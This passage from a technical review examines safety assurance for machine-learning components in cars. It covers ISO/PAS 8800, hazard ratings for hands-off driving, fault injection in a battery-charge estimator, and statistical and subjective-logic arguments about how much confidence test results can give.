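*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. The paper recommends HAZOP and STPA for the requirements and design, when teams are still looking for gaps. In HAZOP, for example, the guide word "no" could lead them to notice that the dataset has no pedestrians at night. The paper recommends FTA and FMEA for the design and implementation. With FTA, analysts can trace a known hazard to missing examples, while a process FMEA covers mistakes in collecting, labelling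 and checking data. The paper bases these recommendations on each method's general strengths and does not compare how many flaws each one finds in the same dataset.

The analysis has to include the test data. ISO/PAS 8800 lists independence as a dataset property, and developers violate it if they put neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and test sets. This flaw can hide a weakness that the test should have revealed, although it does not make the network worse.

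### Hands-off driving on the wrong road

The Qualcomm engineers analyse a module that checks whether a car is on a road where its driver may use hands-off driving. This is a level 2 function, meaning that the car steers but the driver remains responsible. In the hazardous scenario, the car is on a motorway-like road close to a motorway. The module wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

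The engineers rate the severity S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), the exposure E2 (low probability) and the controllability C2 (normally controllable). Under ISO 26262, this combination gets the label QM (quality management) rather than an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. They add that the driver is responsible for activating the function on a suitable road.

The C2 rating is questionable because a driver with both hands off the wheel may react late. The engineers also point out that drivers may not know where the function is safe to use. With a C3 rating (difficult to control), the same hazard would get level A.

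Even with a QM rating, the hazard needs analysis under ISO 21448, because severity and controllability are both above zero. Exposure plays no part in this decision. A QM rating concerns malfunctions, but here the module can give a wrong answer without any fault. The engineers assume, without calculating it, that the remaining risk is too high. They use a cause tree to show how a learning problem in the module could contribute to the collision, and require the car to check its location with diverse sensing methods. From this they derive nine AI safety requirements, including these:

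| Basis | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors of ±5 m, moderate camera noise and light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | Classify at least 99% correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Safety analysis | Compute a confidence score at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 ms |
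| Functional insufficiencies | Every ten minutes, check the sensors; if GPS drift exceeds 10 m, recalibrate or switch to other sensors |
| On-board measures | If combined confidence stays below 0.75 for over 100 ms, reduce the maximum speed and alert the driver |

The safe-state request alerts the driver and starts a controlled deceleration. The engineers present the list as a proof of concept, but it also shows why derived requirements need checking.

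The reliability requirement contains two very different limits: 99% accuracy and at most one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, the module produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours. The first limit allows 1,800 of them to be wrong but, if each output counts as a classification, the second allows only one (own calculation). The limits would agree if "one false classification" meant one continuous six-minute error, but a car travelling at 100 km/h would cover 10 km in that time. The requirement therefore has to define what counts as one error and how long it may last.

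The confidence threshold helps only if the module reports low confidence when it is wrong. If it reports 0.95 for the wrong road, it does not trigger a safe-state request. Developers would have to test whether errors on closely spaced parallel roads come with low confidence. The request also ends a function that is already running, while the hazard begins when the car offers the function. The engineers recommend cautious activation conditions, but their list has no confidence threshold for offering the function.

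Some of the other figures fit together poorly. The robustness requirement covers GPS errors up to 5 m, but the car may keep operating normally with a drift of up to 10 m. If the two confidence scores are the same, a falling score triggers the safe-state request at 0.80, before it drops below 0.75 and triggers the milder response, which is then too late to be useful. Another requirement slows the car to 10 km/h or less if its position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds. On a motorway, this could cause a rear-end collision, so analysts also have to check the safety measures for new hazards.

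The engineers then compare test results with a risk target, for example at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This would probably also cause more unnecessary alerts and braking. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. To meet the example target, no more than one in 1,000 of these errors could lead to an undesired event (own calculation). The engineers do not show how the car would achieve this.

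### Stuck bits in a battery-charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues treat their battery-charge estimator as a sensor and start with the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors. The output can be out of range, have a constant offset, stick at a plausible value or oscillate. Poor or outdated training data can contribute to the same failures. For example, a network trained only on new batteries might give estimates with an offset for an aged battery.

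The most severe hazard arises if the estimate is too low. The car may then keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

The estimator is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of measurements, here 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature for each estimate. Skoglund and colleagues used an existing trained network and public data from a lithium-ion cell. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They compared the resulting estimates with those from the undisturbed data, using the absolute deviation and the root mean square error (RMSE), a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

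Each input is a 64-bit number with one sign bit, 11 exponent bits that set its scale, and 52 bits for its digits. The experiment covered bits 3 to 64 because faults in the first two could have crashed the program. That makes 372 combinations of bit, fault type and input (own calculation).

| Input | Effect on the estimates | Largest effect of an exponent bit stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Largest | Bit 11, below about 44% charge |
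| Current | Second largest | Bit 12, above about 73% charge |
| Temperature | Smallest | Bit 12, below about 33% charge |

Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, yet temperature had the smallest effect on the estimates. Engineers therefore cannot judge the danger of a sensor fault from the size of the disturbance alone. The network's settings suited data recorded at 25°C, so the inputs' relative effects may differ for a cold battery.

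The results also suggest which faults a simple range check could catch. The software scales all inputs to between 0 and 1. For values from 0.25 up to 1, an exponent bit stuck at 1 either changes nothing or pushes the value to 1 or above, where a range check can usually detect it. An exponent bit stuck at 0 makes the value smaller but keeps it within the normal range (own calculations). Detecting that fault requires comparing the value with another sensor or with the battery's expected behaviour.

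The experiment gives only limited evidence about overcharging, the main hazard. Absolute deviation and RMSE ignore the sign of an error, so an estimate 20 percentage points too low counts the same as one 20 points too high. The data also cover only discharging. Skoglund and colleagues consider the results illustrative for charging too, but an assessor would need signed errors from charging cycles and a limit on how far an estimate may fall below the true value.

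A stuck bit is also a malfunction, not a functional insufficiency. The experiment shows how the network responds to corrupted inputs, but not whether its training data cover old batteries or cold weather. Because the experiment compares the network's estimates under the fault with its own undisturbed estimates, the results don't show errors that are present in both.

### Monitors around AI components

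Skoglund and colleagues propose a non-AI monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the charge estimate before the battery overheats. Developers can then assign strict safety requirements to the monitor, which is simpler to verify than the network. If the monitor doesn't catch every dangerous failure of the network, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor to future work. In their results, voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates, and the monitor also relies on voltage. If the estimator and the monitor use the same sensor, one fault could corrupt both the estimate and the check. An independent voltage measurement would reduce this risk.

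*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a monitor that checks an AI component against formally specified limits while the component runs. The paper describes this as a clear path to certification under ISO 26262 and a way to enforce limits on behaviour for ISO/PAS 8800. Both uses depend on whether engineers can express the dangerous errors as rules. They can set a maximum battery temperature, but no simple rule reveals a stop sign that the detector has never reported. A monitor could flag a detected sign that disappears between frames. If the detector misses the sign throughout the approach, the car needs another source of information, such as a map or a second detector that does not fail in the same conditions.

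## How much confidence test results can give

If the stop-sign detector passes all the tests its developers planned, an assessor still has to decide whether that is enough evidence to put it on the road. Three subclauses of ISO/PAS 8800 deal with this decision: 8.6 on quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, 12.4 on the particular difficulties of testing machine learning, and 12.5.6 on evaluating the safety-related performance of an AI system. Each takes up about a page in ISO's August 2024 draft, but only the headings are free to read. The Clause 12 requirements that Hawkins restates include no sample size or confidence level.

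ISO had no agreed answer to adopt on how much confidence test results can give. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) write in *A deductive approach to safety assurance* that neither industry nor researchers agree on which methods are sufficient to evaluate safety-critical performance. Simon Burton holds the chair of systems safety at York, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), and the careers site AcademicJobs describes him as convenor of the ISO working group and leader of the work on ISO/PAS 8800.

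### Test mileage without a collision

The simplest evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a system with exactly that rate must have at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore support a claim that fewer than 1% of such tests would fail.

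A whole car needs a long test distance. If the target is at most one collision per 3.85 million km, the car must cover 3 × 3.85 = 11.55 million km without a collision. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 500 km a day, would need about 230 days. If one collision happens, the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km. A car twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of completing the original distance without a collision (own calculations).

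*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling and colleagues' account of how BMW assured its first level 3 system, calls this problem the "Approval Trap". A manufacturer that builds the car first and then tries to measure its failure rate by driving needs a large fleet and many years.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) name controllability, observability and repeatability as three further problems. On a public road, testers cannot make fog appear at a junction where a branch hides half the stop sign. They may not know how thick the fog was or which signs the network missed. After changing the software, they cannot drive through exactly the same scene again. Simulation helps with all three problems, but testers then have to show that simulated fog affects the network as real fog does.

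Updates multiply the test driving needed, because kilometres driven before retraining do not directly count for the retrained network. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, expect the time between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. Repeating the 11.55 million km every month would take about 770 cars, each driving 500 km a day (own calculation).

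### Forty thousand tests and two doubts

Developers can test a component much faster on stored images than by driving. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti use an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) in which a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. The sampling error is about 0.07 percentage points either way (own calculation), so the margin looks comfortable.

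The calculation assumes that the labels are correct and that the test data resemble what the car will encounter. In the example, 997 of 1,000 checked labels are correct. A wrong label can hide a failure. If an annotator overlooked a stop sign and the network also misses it, the test counts as passed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) pessimistically assumes that every labelling fault hides a safety-related failure. Counting the 0.3% of wrong labels as failures, on top of the 0.5% of failed tests, leaves a success rate of 99.2% (own calculation), still well above the target.

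Unrepresentative data can distort the result more. Suppose only 400 of the 40,000 images show fog and all 200 failures are among them. The component then misses half the signs in fog, but this lowers the overall success rate only to 99.5% because fog makes up 1% of the test. If 5% of the signs on the road appear in fog, the success rate drops to 97.5% and the component fails its target (own calculation with invented figures). More images with the same share of fog would give the same misleading 99.5%.

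Burton and his co-authors express both doubts in *subjective logic*, a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, set out the formulas. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. With *r* passed and *s* failed tests, they are

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

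The 2 is a default amount of doubt, which matters less as tests accumulate. Analysts turn an opinion into a single estimate by adding part of the uncertainty, normally half, to the belief. The opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution for the true success rate, which they can use to calculate a 95% interval.

In *trust discounting*, an analyst who doubts the data multiplies both the belief and the disbelief by the belief that the data are sound, and the amount removed becomes uncertainty. Similarly, someone who hears a confident report from a witness who may be unreliable becomes less sure of the report but no surer of its opposite.

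Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti report an estimate of 98.76% after accounting for both doubts, with a lower bound below the target. Herd and Burton's formulas give this estimate if the belief that the data are representative is set to 0.99, as in the last row below (own calculations).

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
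| Test results alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| With doubts about labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| With doubts about representativeness too | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

Doubt about how representative the dataset is pushes the lower bound below 98%, which the labels alone would not do. Even four million tests of the same quality would leave the uncertainty at 0.015, the same as about 130 fully trusted tests. To keep the lower bound at 98%, the belief in representativeness would have to be about 0.999 (own calculations). People can check a thousand labels and count the mistakes, but they have no similar way to measure representativeness, so the result depends on an expert's choice between 0.99 and 0.999.

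The estimate of 98.76% also depends on the convention of counting half the uncertainty as failures. If analysts counted only 2% of it as failures, in line with the target, the estimate would return to 99.5%, but the lower bound would be about 97.8%, still just short of the target (own calculations). The finding that the evidence is insufficient therefore depends less on this convention than the estimate does.

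A sample size can overstate the evidence when many of the images show the same object. Herd and Burton trained a network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and tested it on 480 images of construction signs. It recognised 470, a measured rate of 98% with a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. But the benchmark has 30 images of each physical sign, so the 480 images show only about 16 signs (own calculation). All ten misses could be of the same sign, and the real uncertainty is larger than a formula for 480 independent tests would give.

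Herd and Burton then discount the result for the network's calibration, meaning how well its confidence scores match its actual success, and lower their cautious estimate to 94%. This step is debatable because the count already includes the ten misses, and poor calibration, though it may accompany misses, does not make that count wrong. When they also assume that the dataset covers 90% of the specified combinations of conditions, the lower bound falls to 70%. They acknowledge that further empirical work must show how well such distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

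### BMW's three sensors

Werling and colleagues reduce the mileage by measuring parts of the car separately and calculating how they work together. In their example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. This *two-out-of-three voting* also prevents a single false detection from triggering the brakes.

In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers add one imaginary miss and one imaginary detection to each record, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. This is the same default doubt as the 2 in subjective logic, and it prevents a sensor with no recorded misses from counting as perfect. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

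*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term corrects for encounters in which all three sensors miss, which the other terms count three times. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete braking function, a team would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters, which is about 100 times as much data as this method needs.

This is an average estimate and does not have the 95% confidence of the 3/*p* rule. If each sensor's true miss rate were at its 95% upper limit, the result would be 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly six times higher (own calculation).

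The independence assumption matters far more. Suppose that once in 10,000 encounters (10⁻⁴), at least two sensors miss the pedestrian for the same reason, such as a parked van hiding the pedestrian until the last moment. That probability alone is about nine times the calculated total, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such failure. To show by testing alone that shared failures are rarer than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the team would need about 270,000 encounters without one, which is more than the number of encounters the method was supposed to save (own calculations).

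Werling and colleagues treat the sensors as independent because they use different physical principles, but only for a "first analysis", and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. The sensors could still miss the same object because of a shared weakness in their software. If developers train the networks for all three sensors on recordings from the same sunny test region, all three may be weak at recognising a pedestrian with an umbrella. An assessor should therefore ask for tests that target such shared causes, in addition to each sensor's miss rate.

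### Where component targets come from

A test result also needs a justified target, which Werling and colleagues find missing for AI components at level 3 and above.

They see no such problem at lower levels of automation, because the driver can step in. For a lane-keeping function, a simple limit on the steering force prevents a violent swerve, which no driver could control. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so one such failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable. About 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would support that figure (own calculation), which is a practical amount of testing. A level 3 car cannot rely on the driver as much, so its safety depends far more on its perception components.

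According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk target down to component level but doesn't explain clearly how. Under ISO 26262, developers should fix every error they find, but a perception system will always miss an occasional pedestrian. BMW's method simulates many randomly chosen driving situations with realistic sensor errors and estimates how often people come to harm. Sensitivity analysis then identifies the uncertainties that affect the result most, so engineers know where better data would help. The system studied drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the paper's numerical examples are deliberately simplified. The method may be much harder to apply in a city, where there are many more kinds of situation to model.

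Researchers close to the specification address the link between safety requirements and an automotive perception component in *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins, Burton and co-authors, 2025). A traceable chain from the car to the component lets an assessor question each step, but one case study does not provide a general method for setting the numbers in the requirements.

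Tracing also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody specified. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), by Burton and Herd, uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they write down. The gap grows as the environment and the system become more complex, and as the system takes over more decisions from people. For example, a specification might cover every fixed stop sign but omit the one that a road worker holds up by hand. A detector could then pass all its tests, and the car could still drive past the worker.

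End-to-end driving models make the breakdown even harder. They go straight from sensor data to a driving path, so they may have no separate stop-sign output whose misses testers can count and no sensor channels that vote independently. Developers can still test the car's behaviour, but they face the mileage problem again unless they add independent monitors or intermediate outputs that they can test separately.

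### Weighing evidence in an assurance argument

In the absence of general thresholds, ISO relies on an assurance argument for each project. Burton and Herd adopt a hierarchy of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow that shows why numbers are combined with qualitative arguments. A confidence interval describes uncertainty when the possible outcomes and the process that produces them are known. It gives little indication of whether the evidence is complete, and no reliable information about situations that nobody has thought of. Analysts then have to give reasons, such as why they believe their list of weather conditions is complete.

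Burton and Herd build on a method that separates the safety argument from a second argument about how far to trust it. The two meet at *assurance claim points*, where developers justify an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Annex B of ISO's draft includes an example of each. For the 40,000 tests, applied to stop signs, they might look like this:

| Claim point | Doubt | Possible support |
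|---|---|---|
| Context | The tests contain too little fog | Weather records and recordings from the intended roads |
| Evidence | Some labels hide failures | An independent check of a random sample |
| Inference | A 98% pass rate may not make the car stop reliably | Tests of complete approaches to signs |

At each point, developers give reasons for the claim, identify the remaining doubts and explain why those doubts are small enough to accept. If they cannot explain why a doubt is acceptable, they know what to do next, such as record more data in fog. They could not learn this from a single confidence score.

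Herd, Zacchi and Burton also consider what happens when the assumptions behind the tests are false, which test scores leave out. One branch of their argument covers performance while the camera works within its specified conditions, and another covers the car's ability to detect when the camera is outside them and switch the function off. Suppose the conditions hold 99% of the time and the detector then finds 98% of signs. If a monitor handles 90% of the remaining cases safely, the overall figure is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 90% = 97.9%. Without the monitor, and if the detector finds nothing outside its conditions, the figure is 97.0% (own calculation with invented figures).

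Burton and Herd acknowledge that scoring a whole argument requires someone to supply confidence values, which are partly subjective. Another approach counts how many identified doubts developers have resolved. Herd and Burton point out that resolving three out of five doubts does not mean the claim has a 60% probability of being true, since the two open doubts may be the serious ones.

### Evidence from cars in use

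A manufacturer that has sold many cars can accumulate mileage quickly. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving 30 km a day covers 11.55 million km in about four days (own calculation). Developers can use this mileage when they re-evaluate the assurance argument under Clause 14. In ISO's draft, that clause also has headings for evaluating risk in the field and re-approving retrained models.

This evidence becomes available after the public has been exposed to the risk. One remedy is a staged release, in which a small number of cars drive under tight restrictions that the manufacturer relaxes as they accumulate safe operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad, describes statistical work that supports such releases. It also describes methods for counting evidence from before an update partly towards the new version.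 To use these methods, the manufacturer must argue that the update has not made the software worse.

The quality of test records matters as much as their number. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car proceed or to intervene. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervening unnecessarily twice and failing to intervene when needed twice. A coarse log might record only that there were four failures, without separating the two types. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

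Even a detailed log does not always show whether the monitor's decision was correct. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model of how other drivers would have reacted. Successive decisions, like successive camera images, are also not independent trials.

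Missed stop signs leave no record in the detector's output, so the manufacturer has to find them by comparing detections with a map, checking stored images later, or looking for cases in which the driver braked and the software did not.

Researchers are also developing ways to update the safety argument with such observations while a car is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones. A sample this large leaves an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so before driving begins, the method adds uncertainty to reflect doubts about the dataset. *CUBICS* (2026) concerns performance estimates that account for the current situation. For the stop-sign detector, such an estimate could prompt the car to slow down in fog, provided the car can detect the fog.
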